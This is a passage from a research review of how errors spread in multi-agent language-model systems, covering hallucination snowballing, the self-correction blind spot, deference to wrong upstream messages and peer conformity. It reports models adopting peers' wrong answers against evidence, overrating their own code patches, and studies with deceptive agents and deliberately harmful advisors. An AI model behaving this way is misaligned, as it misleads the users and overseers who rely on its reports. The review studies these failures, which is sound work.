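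Planting an error changes the starting point as well. If only one agent holds a false claim, the number of agents holding it has more room to rise than to fall. Natural errors are already spread among the agents, and some are slips that another model wouldn't repeat. These differences fit Jamshidi's experiments, in which hallucination grew only when the researcher had planted errors. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found a similar contrast in a task where agents pool their observations. Discussion raised the share of teams where most agents favored the true answer by 10.83 points. When one agent was deceptive, discussion instead raised the share where most favored the false answer by 15.83 points. The 15.83-point rise is weaker evidence about hallucination, because a deceptive agent may argue for its claim more persistently than an honestly mistaken one.

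Even within one chain, the choice of measure can reverse the result. Suppose the research agent's note contains four statements, including the false $480 million revenue figure, and the finished note contains twenty, two of which rest on that figure. The share of false statements has fallen from 25% to 10%, but their number has doubled and the original error has survived. Averaging over claims, as *Hallucination Cascade* does, would show errors fading, while tracking the revenue figure would show that it persisted.

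An average also improves when an agent deletes a false claim, even if no one noticed it was false. If the writer cuts the false revenue figure to save space but keeps "rapid expansion", a count of deleted claims would show an improvement, even though "rapid expansion" is still based on that figure.

Some measures instead show growth where there is none, because they count false claims that an agent only reports as someone else's. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) separated these reports from the claims that agents made as their own, and an apparent rise in hallucination disappeared.

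The word "amplification" can also be misleading. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that errors were amplified 17.2 times in teams of independent agents and 4.4 times in teams with an orchestrator. These figures estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. The 17.2 figure also comes from teams whose agents never read one another's messages, so they could not pass errors to one another.

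## Why do models correct others' errors and miss the same errors in their own text?

A team of agents can recover from an error only if one of them notices it, and the agent that wrote the error often misses it despite having the knowledge to catch it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this early by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 whether certain numbers are prime, whether a US senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities.

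ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always wrote "yes" or "no" first and justified it afterwards. GPT-4, for example, answered that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745 (which is 9,685). Asked separately, it recognized that 13 is not a factor of 9,677. When each model was shown the false claims from its own justifications in a new session, ChatGPT recognized 67% of them as false and GPT-4 87%.

Zhang and colleagues call this hallucination snowballing, in which a model commits to a mistake and then makes further false claims that fit it. They attribute this to the model opening with "yes" or "no", which takes one step, when the questions take several steps to solve. Once that word is in the context, defending it is the most coherent way to continue. Asking the models to reason before answering made wrong answers much rarer, but about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers still included a claim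 it could recognize as false.

The experiment shows that the models had the knowledge, but not why they failed to use it. The new session removed the earlier answer, presented the claim as someone else's, and replaced a hard question with an easy one, all at the same time. In the paper's examples, the right answer to the follow-up question was also always "no", which would favor a model that tends to say no.

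### Snowballing in larger models

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured whether one unsupported claim makes the next more likely in long factual answers. Qwen3 models wrote the answers without extended reasoning, and another model checked their claims by searching the web. The middle row below is calculated from the other two.

| | Smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) | Larger model (8 billion) |
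|---|---|---|
| Chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one | 74% | 29% |
| Chance of an unsupported claim after an unsupported one | about 80% | about 50% |
| Ratio | 1.08 | 1.71 |

An unsupported claim raised the risk of another by 8% in the smallest model and 71% in the larger one, so snowballing grew with model size in relative terms. But the larger model was less likely to make an unsupported claim whether or not it had already made one, so the paper's title makes it sound worse than it was. Part of the increase may also reflect subject matter, because a model that gets one detail of an obscure topic wrong will probably have trouble with the next. Chakrabarti tried to limit this by looking only at answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained.

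In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of subject matter by editing the model's history directly. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. They replaced some earlier totals with wrong ones and scored only whether the model added the next number correctly, so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn didn't count as a new mistake. The more wrong totals the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models did better with long error-free histories, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

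A strong model's errors can also be harder for it to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that DeepSeek, the most accurate of three models, corrected 16.7% of its own errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% and Claude 29.1%. This could be a selection effect, because a model that is right 94% of the time has mostly difficult errors left.

### The same error in two roles

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models fail to correct an error because they lack the knowledge or because they don't use it. It presents the same error to models in two ways. In the external condition, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model writes a reply. In the internal condition, the user's message contains only the question, and the wrong answer is placed at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues.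 Another model judges whether it reaches the right final answer.

The benchmark has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with errors that GPT-4.1 inserted, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had made in earlier work. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an internal error ÷ accuracy after an external error)

A value of 0 means the model does equally well in both roles, and a value of 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own role. On the school problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 1.9% of the time after an internal error and 65.2% of the time after an external one. Its blind spot was 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97.1%. The average over 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Two closed models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

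Because the blind spot is a ratio, a high value doesn't always mean that changing the role will fix many errors. On the harder problems, Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 89%, but its accuracy was 18% even when the error was the user's, so changing the role would still have left more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

Every problem in the benchmark also starts with an error, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model would abandon a right answer under the same conditions. A role that makes a model more critical could lead it to abandon right answers too, as discussion did in ChatEval.

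The two conditions also differ in that the model starts a new reply after the user's error, but is partway through a reply after its own error and can stop there. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the role from that of the position in the conversation. This matters little for a handoff between agents, since the receiver normally gets both a new role marker and a new turn.

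### Training data and the word "Wait"

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples used to train models after their initial training. These examples mostly show polished answers and rarely show an assistant making a mistake and then fixing it. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait", "but" and "however", in several training sets. In five sets of ordinary examples, the median count per example was zero. In two sets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the medians were 30 and 170. Some of the difference arises because reasoning examples are usually much longer.

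If models know how to correct errors but rarely start doing so, a single word might be enough to prompt them. Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the models' own text and let them continue, which reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. The table shows the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| | Trivial questions | School mathematics | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal error | 50% | 18% | 20% |
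| Internal error followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |
| External error | 91% | 88% | 62% |

The models were clearly able to correct many of these errors. But "Wait" is also a strong hint that something is wrong, and in this test there was always an error to find.

To test the training explanation more directly, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included errors and corrections. Over 98% of the examples came from outside mathematics, yet the blind spot on the benchmark fell by 76.0%.

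| | Accuracy after an internal error | Accuracy after an external error | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 14% → 62% | 80% → 68% | 83% → 9% |
| School mathematics | 2% → 36% | 65% → 56% | 97% → 35% |
| Harder mathematics | 2% → 23% | 18% → 30% | 89% → 21% |

The gain in the first column is large, but the 76.0% figure overstates it. On two of the three sets, the model got worse at correcting the user's errors, which narrows the gap without being an improvement. If accuracy on those errors had stayed at 80% on the trivial questions, the blind spot would have fallen to about 22% instead of 9%.

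### A direction for the conversational role

Tsui also looked for the effect of the role inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. As a model reads text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of the error in both conditions and averaged the difference:

d = average of (activations for the internal error − activations for the external error)

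Tsui calls this difference the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of it while the model processes an internal error makes the model's activations more like those for an external error, without changing the text.

Subtracting three times d from the activations raised Llama's accuracy on the school problems from 1.9% to 25.8% and Qwen's from 19.0% to 31.4%. Changing the activations by the same amount in a random direction had almost no effect. Although d came from the school problems, subtracting it also helped Llama on the other two sets and Qwen on the harder of the two. On the trivial questions, Qwen's blind spot was too small for a clear result.

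This is good evidence that the model's representation of the role affects correction, at least in two small models. It isn't the whole explanation, because both models still scored far below their accuracy on external errors (65.2% and 89.5%). The word "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so it must work mainly in some other way.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation instead. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state. For each step of writing, a matrix J describes how the disturbance carries over to the next step, and the product of these matrices gives the total effect:

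F = J₁J₂…J_T

According to their theorem, the blind spot occurs exactly when the spectral radius ρ of F is at least 1, meaning the disturbance doesn't die away. Xie and colleagues use the same quantity for links between agents, but here it applies to the steps within one model's text.

Petrova and Vejsiu's theory doesn't fit Tsui's experiment, which it is supposed to explain. Its proof assumes that a user's error enters as fixed text while the model's own error is an internal disturbance, but Tsui inserted both errors as text. The theory also predicts that a word like "Wait" works if its effect on the model's state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that this threshold is meaningless when ρ is 1 or more, which is where they locate the blind spot. To reproduce Tsui's result for "Wait", they use ρ = 0.95, a value at which their theorem rules out a blind spot.

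Their data are also doubtful. They report an average blind spot of 64.5% for their models, which is identical to Tsui's average for 14 models. But the four text models in another of their tables average about 36%.

### Naming an error and getting the answer right

An independent experiment supports the view that the role matters, but the benefit it found was different. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) inserted a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept the problems where the model didn't correct it unprompted. They then asked the model to audit its reasoning. In some runs, they also repeated the wrong claim word for word as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory.

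The tests covered 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems each. In 10 of the combinations, at least one external role significantly increased how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The best role for each combination raised that rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics, the rate rose from 17% to 70% when the claim appeared as a memory entry.

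Repetition alone doesn't explain this, because repeating the claim within the model's own reasoning raised the share by only about 7 points. Putting the claim in a neutral wrapper without a role raised the share to 40%, and the memory role added the remaining 30 points. General warnings that earlier thoughts might contain errors had a much smaller effect.

However, final answers barely changed. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong step, so they had little room to improve. Tsui's models had much more, probably because they weren't asked to audit anything.

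A silent correction may be good enough for a single user who wants an answer, but in a team of agents it can leave the wrong claim in the transcript for the next agent to read. If the analyst in the revenue example noticed the right figure and used it without comment, the writer could still pick up $480 million from the earlier notes. An explicit correction gives the writer a reason to reject that figure.

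The choice of external role mattered too. For Llama-3.3-70B on mathematics, presenting the claim as a memory entry raised explicit correction by 87 points, while presenting it as a tool result raised it by only 3. On logic puzzles, a user message worked best for the same model. Orchestrators often receive a subagent's work as a tool result, so a developer can't assume that every external role will produce the full effect.

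### Errors that models make themselves

The large effects in these experiments come from errors that researchers inserted. Tsui also collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made themselves, then showed each model its own errors as if a user had made them. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases across models and problem sets. Leaving out the hardest mathematics raised the figures for one source of errors from 6–10% to 10–13%.

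Tsui treats these percentages as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. In the remaining cases, the model may have lacked the knowledge or failed to use it. The blind-spot formula is uninformative here because the set contains only errors that the models had left uncorrected, so accuracy in the internal condition is zero by definition.

Even the 4.3% to 10.8% may not be entirely due to the change of role. Presenting the error again also gave the model a second attempt at the problem, and Tsui didn't report how often a second attempt under the model's own role would have succeeded.

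These rates are much lower than those Zhang and colleagues found for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which identified 67% and 87% of their own errors. The two studies used different models and problems, but they also set different tasks. Zhang and colleagues asked about one isolated claim, such as whether 13 divides 9,677, while Tsui's models had to recover the right answer to the whole problem. Asking a narrow question about a single claim may therefore help as much as presenting the error as someone else's.

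### Correcting while writing and rating afterwards

Reasoning models have little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. On the school problems, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on reasoning examples reached the right answer after 92% of internal errors and 89% of external ones. Qwen3-32B averaged 4.5% after internal errors with its reasoning mode off and 89.4% with it on.

Chen and colleagues' results mostly agree. DeepSeek-R1 explicitly corrected every error in every role, and gpt-oss-20B already corrected 77% of them before any change of role. Qwen3-30B was a partial exception, because the memory role still raised its correction rate by 30 points from 53%.

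In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, reasoning also removed the effect of earlier mistakes. The models' written reasoning didn't refer back to their previous totals, which may be why those mistakes did no harm. But an analyst agent that receives a revenue figure of $480 million and has no other source can't protect itself by ignoring it.

A model with a blind spot near zero handles its own errors about as well as a user's, but it may handle both badly. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that failed solutions in the context pulled reasoning models towards similar errors, even when the solutions were labeled incorrect. The effect was weaker in frontier models than in small ones. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that reasoning models were good at recognizing irrelevant thoughts but recovered poorly when researchers inserted the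 same thoughts into their reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a long context made reasoning models check their work less, and adding "Wait, let's check everything again" recovered part of the lost accuracy.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the good results for reasoning models. The researchers asked models to write patches for real software problems and then rate from 0 to 10 how likely each patch was to be correct. The software's own tests showed which patches worked. The researchers scored the ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

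| Where the patch appeared | AUROC |
|---|---|
| In a user message in a new context | 0.99 |
| In an earlier turn by the model | 0.92 |
| In the same turn as the rating | 0.89 |

A model rating code patches in a new context would have ranked a faulty patch above a working one in about one pair in 100. When it rated patches in the same turn it wrote them, it would have done so in about 11 pairs in 100, mainly because its ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones. Khullar and colleagues call this self-attribution bias.

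The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these ratings. The text names Claude Sonnet 4, but a figure caption describes GPT-5 rating its own patches. The comparison in the table holds either way, because all three values are for a model rating its own work. AUROC stayed at 0.99 when the patch appeared in the rater's own turn but another model had written it. This comparison is less certain because, according to the caption, that test used a different rater, which could account for some of the difference. Ratings across many pairs of models also point to authorship as the cause, since they were inflated mostly when a model judged its own patches.

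Explicitly telling a model that it or another model had written a patch usually changed its average rating by no more than half a point out of 10. The amount of reasoning had no consistent effect either. Both tests used ratings of security risk rather than correctness, so they are only indirect evidence about how models judge whether code works.

The finding on reasoning is compatible with Tsui's because the two studies measure different abilities. Tsui's models could correct an error while they were still writing, which reasoning models practice extensively in training. Khullar and colleagues asked models to judge finished work. They also varied how long one model reasoned, while Tsui compared models with different training or modes. An agent could therefore be good at fixing its calculations as it works and still be too lenient when asked to approve the result.

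### What changes when the output goes to another agent

Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems may partly overcome the blind spot, because an error in one agent's output is external to the agent that receives it. The benchmark doesn't test this on a team of agents. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes the same mechanism for reviews in a fresh session, but doesn't measure the blind spot.

The experiments suggest that a developer should give the first agent's work to the second in a user message in a new context. Khullar and colleagues got their best ratings by moving the patch this way, even though the model rating it had also written it. On this evidence, a second agent can run on the same model and still judge the first agent's work well. Writing "another agent produced this" above text that remains in the receiver's own turn would probably achieve much less, because stated authorship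 had little effect.

However, models also copy errors from text they didn't write. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that over 75% of models' wrong choices on a multiple-choice test repeated a mistake already in the context, whether it came from the user or the model.

A change of role can only help a receiver use knowledge or evidence it already has. If the analyst in the revenue example had miscalculated and reported growth from $400 million to $480 million as 25%, the writer could redo the division and find 20%. Seeing the figure as the analyst's claim might make the writer more likely to do so. But the writer can't correct the $480 million figure without the filing, whoever appears to have written it. When accuracy is zero in both roles, Tsui's formula sets the blind spot to zero, and the model has no hidden ability that a new role could bring out.

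## Does a receiving agent judge what it is sent?

Models correct more errors when the errors appear to come from someone else, but a receiver may still accept a sender's claim without checking it. In that case, presenting another agent's output as external input would remove the receiver's bias against correcting its own errors but not its tendency to defer to the sender. A direct test is to give a receiver a wrong message together with evidence that contains the right answer.

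### A wrong draft next to the right evidence

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, ran this test on a single handoff, in which one agent drafts an answer and a second reviews it and gives the final one. Of their five benchmarks, one tests writing database queries, three test answering questions that require facts from several passages, and one tests reading comprehension. The receiver always had the database description or the relevant passages, so it could work without the sender. The researchers changed only the message, giving the receiver either no message, the sender's original, or a version rewritten to reach the opposite conclusion.

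Gong and colleagues tested five models as the receiver. They counted a question as one the receiver could answer alone if it answered correctly in at least two of three runs without a message. In 297 of 2,667 such cases (11%), the receiver gave a wrong answer after seeing the sender's message. Kimi K2.6 had the highest error rate, on database queries, where it answered wrongly in 24 of 75 such cases (32%).

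Messages also helped. On the four benchmarks other than reading comprehension, the receivers corrected 202 of 966 wrong answers and lost 274 of 2,184 right ones. The table gives each receiver's totals out of 630 questions.

| Receiver | Right without a message | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Right with the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 361 (57%) | 43 | 74 | 392 (62%) |
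| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 388 (62%) | 50 | 72 | 410 (65%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 455 (72%) | 76 | 27 | 406 (64%) |
| GLM-5 | 483 (77%) | 54 | 12 | 441 (70%) |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 497 (79%) | 51 | 17 | 463 (73%) |

The sender in these runs was GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. Its messages helped the two weakest receivers but made the three strongest do worse than they would have with no message. The stronger receivers had fewer mistakes to correct, but they gave up right answers about as often as the weaker ones did. With a better sender, GPT-5.4, GPT-4o-mini's gain on MuSiQue, one of the multi-passage benchmarks, rose from 8 points to 29.

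These losses seem large compared with Xie and colleagues' finding that false claims inserted as ordinary messages rarely corrupted a team's final product. The kind of message may explain the difference, since Gong and colleagues' receiving agents got a complete draft answer to the exact question they were working on.

### What the receiver follows

A wrong message could do harm by confusing the receiver or by giving it an answer to copy. Gong and colleagues audited 82 of the lost answers and found that 77 (94%) matched the sender's wrong answer. The results with the rewritten messages also suggest copying. The table shows the receiver's accuracy on MuSiQue and on HotpotQA, another multi-passage benchmark.

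| Benchmark | Sender's original answer | No message | Original message | Message with the opposite conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Wrong | 57% | 37% | 67% |
| HotpotQA | Right | 91% | 96% | 57% |
| MuSiQue | Wrong | 11% | 8% | 50% |
| MuSiQue | Right | 68% | 90% | 51% |

The rewriting changed some of the sender's reasoning along with its conclusion. In a narrower test, the researchers changed only the final answer and at most one sentence that stated it. In this test, GPT-4o-mini lost 12 of 48 right answers on MuSiQue, and DeepSeek lost 13 of 51. No receiver lost more than one right answer on database queries, so how easily a conclusion sways a receiver depends on the task.

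In another of their tests, receivers saw the same wrong HotpotQA messages under different labels. GPT-4o-mini lost 17 of 64 right answers when the label named a teammate, 16 when it named an "unverified tool", and 18 when there was no label. It still lost 16 when told that the evidence took precedence over the draft. Without any message, it lost one. The other two receivers showed no significant differences between labels, although DeepSeek's losses ranged from 7 to 10 of 64, so a small effect is possible.

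These labels all presented the message as outside text, so the test is consistent with the evidence on the self-correction blind spot. It also suggests that calling a message's source unreliable may add little once the message is external.

Having the receiver answer before it saw the message didn't protect it from wrong messages. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably protect it either, even though DeepSeek and Kimi cited relevant evidence in almost every answer that a wrong message overturned. In one example, the question was which of two directors is from the United States. According to the evidence, Wayne Wang was born in Hong Kong and W. D. Richter in Connecticut. DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", then adopted that answer "for consistency".

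Reasoning protected the receiver much better against errors the researchers had planted than against the sender's natural errors. On HotpotQA, planted errors overturned 45% of DeepSeek's right answers without reasoning and 9% with it, but reasoning barely changed the share overturned by natural errors. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overstate how much reasoning protects a receiver.

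### Correction and preservation

A good receiver has to accept a right message when its own answer is wrong and reject a wrong message when its own answer is right. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, measure these abilities separately. Three agents running on the same small model, Qwen3-4B, first answer each question independently. Each then reconsiders its answer after reading a message from one of the others. The two rates are:

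correction rate = P(receiver ends right, given that it started wrong and the sender was right)

preservation rate = P(receiver ends right, given that it started right and the sender was wrong)

A receiver that never changes its answer has a correction rate of 0% and a preservation rate of 100%. One that always copies the sender has the reverse. Both average 50%, so the average alone can't distinguish them. An average above 50% means that the receiver switches from wrong answers to right ones more often than from right answers to wrong ones.

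Li and colleagues compared sending only the sender's answer with sending its full reasoning:

| Benchmark | Correction, answer only | Correction, full reasoning | Preservation, answer only | Preservation, full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 39% | 80% | 80% | 42% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 39% | 81% | 63% | 35% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 39% | 51% | 71% | 52% |
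| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 56% | 75% | 63% | 47% |

Sending the full reasoning made the sender more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. The average of the correction and preservation rates changed by −3 to +7 points, with no statistically significant changes. Sending only the answer may simply expose the receiver to less persuasion. Li and colleagues compared answer-only messages with a hypothetical rule that sends the full reasoning at random and otherwise sends nothing. They found no clear difference in correction between the two at the same preservation rate.

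Almost none of this shows up in overall accuracy. On GSM8K, estimated accuracy ranged only from 94.68% to 94.79% across the methods compared, including two that passed the model's internal representations instead of text. Among methods that sent a message, preservation ranged from 47% to 74%.

Accuracy is an average over four starting situations (both agents right, both wrong, only the sender right, and only the receiver right), weighted by how often each occurs. On most GSM8K questions, all the agents were right from the start, so their messages had little to change. The receiver was wrong and the sender right in only 92 revisions, and the reverse was true in another 92. Gains in the first group and losses in the second largely cancelled out. In the 564 revisions on questions that at least one agent had got wrong, receivers gave just 5 fewer right answers when sent full reasoning than when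 sent no message.

### One colleague or several

Gong et al. and Li et al. studied deference to a single sender. When several agents agree, their number may also influence the receiver. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) compared the two cases in 23 open models. Each model answered alone, then answered again after reading what other models had supposedly said. The table shows how often a model gave up a right answer for the wrong one its peers named.

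| Peers' answers | MMLU (general knowledge, multiple choice) | GPQA (hard science, multiple choice) | SimpleQA (short factual answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one peer right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four peers, all wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

On MMLU, four wrong peers had about twice the effect of one, which is less than if each had influenced the model independently. If each peer had an independent 11.2% chance of persuading the model, at least one of the four would persuade it 38% of the time. Models also conformed more on subjects where they were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.92 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 MMLU subjects.

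The number of peers made a sharper difference in a clinical study, *Agents Catching Agents* (2026). A single peer that named an arbitrary wrong answer changed the outcome in none of 20 cases, while two peers that named the same wrong answer got it adopted in 15 of 40. These peers gave only their answers, and a lone peer can be much more persuasive when it argues for its answer. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), GPT-4o adopted one peer's wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it saw only the answer, and 87.0% of the time when the peer added wrong reasoning specific to the question. Both rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions on which models had already switched to wrong answers. Reasons seem to matter less when they come from a majority. When Hussain and Nielbo's four wrong peers added a one-line reason, conformity on MMLU rose by only 2 points.

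Majorities also mislead models more easily than they correct them. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, showed four small open models the answers of six simulated peers. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers were split and 62.9% when all six were wrong. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers when the peers were split and 51.5% when all six were right. Part of this gap is probably because the questions a model gets wrong tend to be harder. The models also differed widely. When all six peers were wrong, Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18% of its right answers and Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 96%.

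*When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2025) found that older models' opinions held steady under low peer pressure, then shifted sharply as pressure increased. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its opinion only when over 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini changed its opinion when only a minority did.

Whether a model conforms to a majority also depends on which group the majority belongs to. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open models a wrong answer from seven peers. The models conformed 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label, 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group, and 7.6% when they belonged to another. Even when the groups were just meaningless labels, Group Blue and Group Green, conformity to the other group dropped to 4.2%.

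Soffer and colleagues point out that the models were discounting outsiders rather than checking facts. Conformity rose to 21.4% when one outsider gave the right answer against a wrong majority from the model's own group, which supports this. Labeling an agent as an outsider can therefore make a receiver copy it less without making the receiver better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Step-by-step reasoning cut conformity to unlabeled peers by half, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects.

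### What suspicion costs

Telling receivers to be more suspicious can lower accuracy. Li and colleagues first asked receivers to assess messages critically, then tried a stricter procedure in which the receiver had to test the sender's claims against the problem and check its own reasoning before deciding. On MedQA with full reasoning, preservation rose from 42% to 67%, but correction fell from 80% to 57%.

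The next table applies these rates to 100 disagreements in which exactly one of the two agents is right. It assumes the rates stay the same when the mix of cases changes.

| Receiver's approach | Right answers if the sender is right in 70 cases and the receiver in 30 | Right answers if the sender is right in 30 cases and the receiver in 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical assessment | 56 + 13 = 69 | 24 + 30 = 54 |
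| Stricter procedure | 40 + 20 = 60 | 17 + 47 = 64 |
| No message | 5 + 29 = 34 | 2 + 69 = 71 |

In each sum, the first number is how many wrong answers the receiver corrected, and the second is how many right answers it kept. If the sender is usually right, the stricter procedure gives 9 fewer right answers per 100 disagreements. It helps only if the receiver is right in more than about 48% of disagreements. An analyst with no access to the filing would rarely be right that often when it disagrees with a research agent that has read it.

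Hussain and Nielbo found the same trade-off in prompts meant to reduce conformity. Among the prompts that asked for an immediate answer, every one that significantly helped models keep right answers also made them less likely to accept right answers from peers. On MMLU, the strongest prompt, which asked the model to reflect, gained 7.9 points on keeping right answers and lost 15.3 on accepting them from peers. Another prompt, written specifically to avoid the trade-off, gained 4.9 points and lost 10.7.

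In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a one-sentence warning that extra information might be unreliable recovered part of the accuracy that agents lost to a false passage, and it did not measurably reduce accuracy when the passage was true. However, the false information came from a supplied passage rather than another agent's answer, so the warning may not work as well between agents.

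Agents can also fail by not listening enough. According to *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams underperformed by 6.3% to 41.1% even when told which member was the expert, because they compromised instead of using the expert's knowledge. In *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026), current frontier models played a game in which only one of four agents knew which room carried a penalty. Agents that challenged an honest warning entered that room twice as often as agents that didn't. This is only a correlation. Agents already inclined towards the room may have been more likely to challenge the warning.

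Removing a message altogether has similar costs. When Gong and colleagues removed only messages they knew to be wrong, accuracy rose by 10.9 points on database queries and 1.7 points on 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-passage benchmark. Removing right messages lowered it by 20.7 and 25.4 points. If p is the share of removed messages that really are wrong, removal pays off when:

p × gain from removing a wrong message > (1 − p) × loss from removing a right one

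The break-even value of p is about 66% for database queries and 94% for 2WikiMultihopQA. Gong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to detect wrong messages. Of the messages it flagged, 92% were in fact wrong on database queries, but only 35% were on 2WikiMultihopQA. Removing the flagged messages raised accuracy on database queries from 40.0% to 46.0% and lowered it on 2WikiMultihopQA from 74.2% to 73.0%. Removal may explain little of the gain on database queries, because simply rerunning the same receiver on the flagged questions gave 44.7%.

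### Recognizing bad advice and acting on it

Frontier models also follow advice that they can recognize as bad. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2026 on tasks such as choosing a safe code change or avoiding a fraudulent listing. An advisor that knew the solution gave either helpful or deliberately harmful suggestions. Good advice raised the success rate by an average of 19.9 points, and bad advice lowered it by 40.6. A hallucination might do less damage than advice designed to mislead.

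When asked to rate the advised action from −1 to 1, the models gave bad advice an average of −0.47 and good advice 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models could evaluate advice but trusted the advisor too readily. They therefore built a system that prompts the model three times, in separate contexts, to identify the advised action, to rate that action without seeing the advisor's argument, and to choose an action without seeing the advice. When the model's choice differs from the advised action, the system follows the advice only if its running estimate of the advisor's usefulness exceeds its estimate of the model's own ability.

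This recovered 36.4 points under bad advice but lost 17.2 points under good advice. On those averages, the system helps overall only if more than about 32% of the advice is bad. A simple warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18.1 points and lost 15.6, so it helps overall only if more than about 46% of the advice is bad.

Hussain and Nielbo found that reasoning before answering can improve both sides of the trade-off. On MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, it helped models keep 7.2 points more of their own right answers and accept 9.6 points more of their peers' right answers. Reasoning had no clear effect on either measure in subjects that depend on recall. Working out an answer gives the receiver information that doesn't come from its peers, whereas a warning only changes how much weight the receiver gives to their answers.

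Some current agents seek independent information without a special procedure. *The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) reports that frontier models repairing software in teams typically verified one another's claims before acting on them. Those agents could inspect the code and run tests, but the analyst in the revenue example has no comparable way to check the research agent's figure. Telling the analyst to distrust that agent would therefore make it doubt a correct $408 million as readily as a false $480 million.

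## How can agents' contexts be kept apart, and what should pass between them?

Warnings can make a receiver doubt true claims as well as false ones, so a developer may do better to isolate the agents' contexts and control what the receiver reads. But agents working on the same task have to share some information, and in the revenue example that information is the false figure.

What an agent sends to other agents should be a limited contribution to their work, and it shouldn't steer what they do until someone has verified it. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe this aim in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey mostly about attacks.

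### From a filtered transcript to no contact

The table starts with the full transcript for comparison, then lists the main techniques roughly from loosest to strictest. It applies them to the handoff in which the research agent reports revenue of $480 million to the analyst, although the filing gives $408 million.

| What passes | What the analyst reads | Could the analyst catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
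| Full transcript | The filing, the research agent's reasoning and its report | Yes, by comparing the report with the filing |
| Filtered transcript | Whatever the filter leaves | Only if the filter leaves the filing |
| A result, sent to a fresh context | An assignment that includes $480 million | No |
| Structured fields | Revenue: 480. Unit: $ million | Only if a field quotes the filing |
| A reference to a stored file | $480 million and a link to the filing | Yes, if it opens the file |
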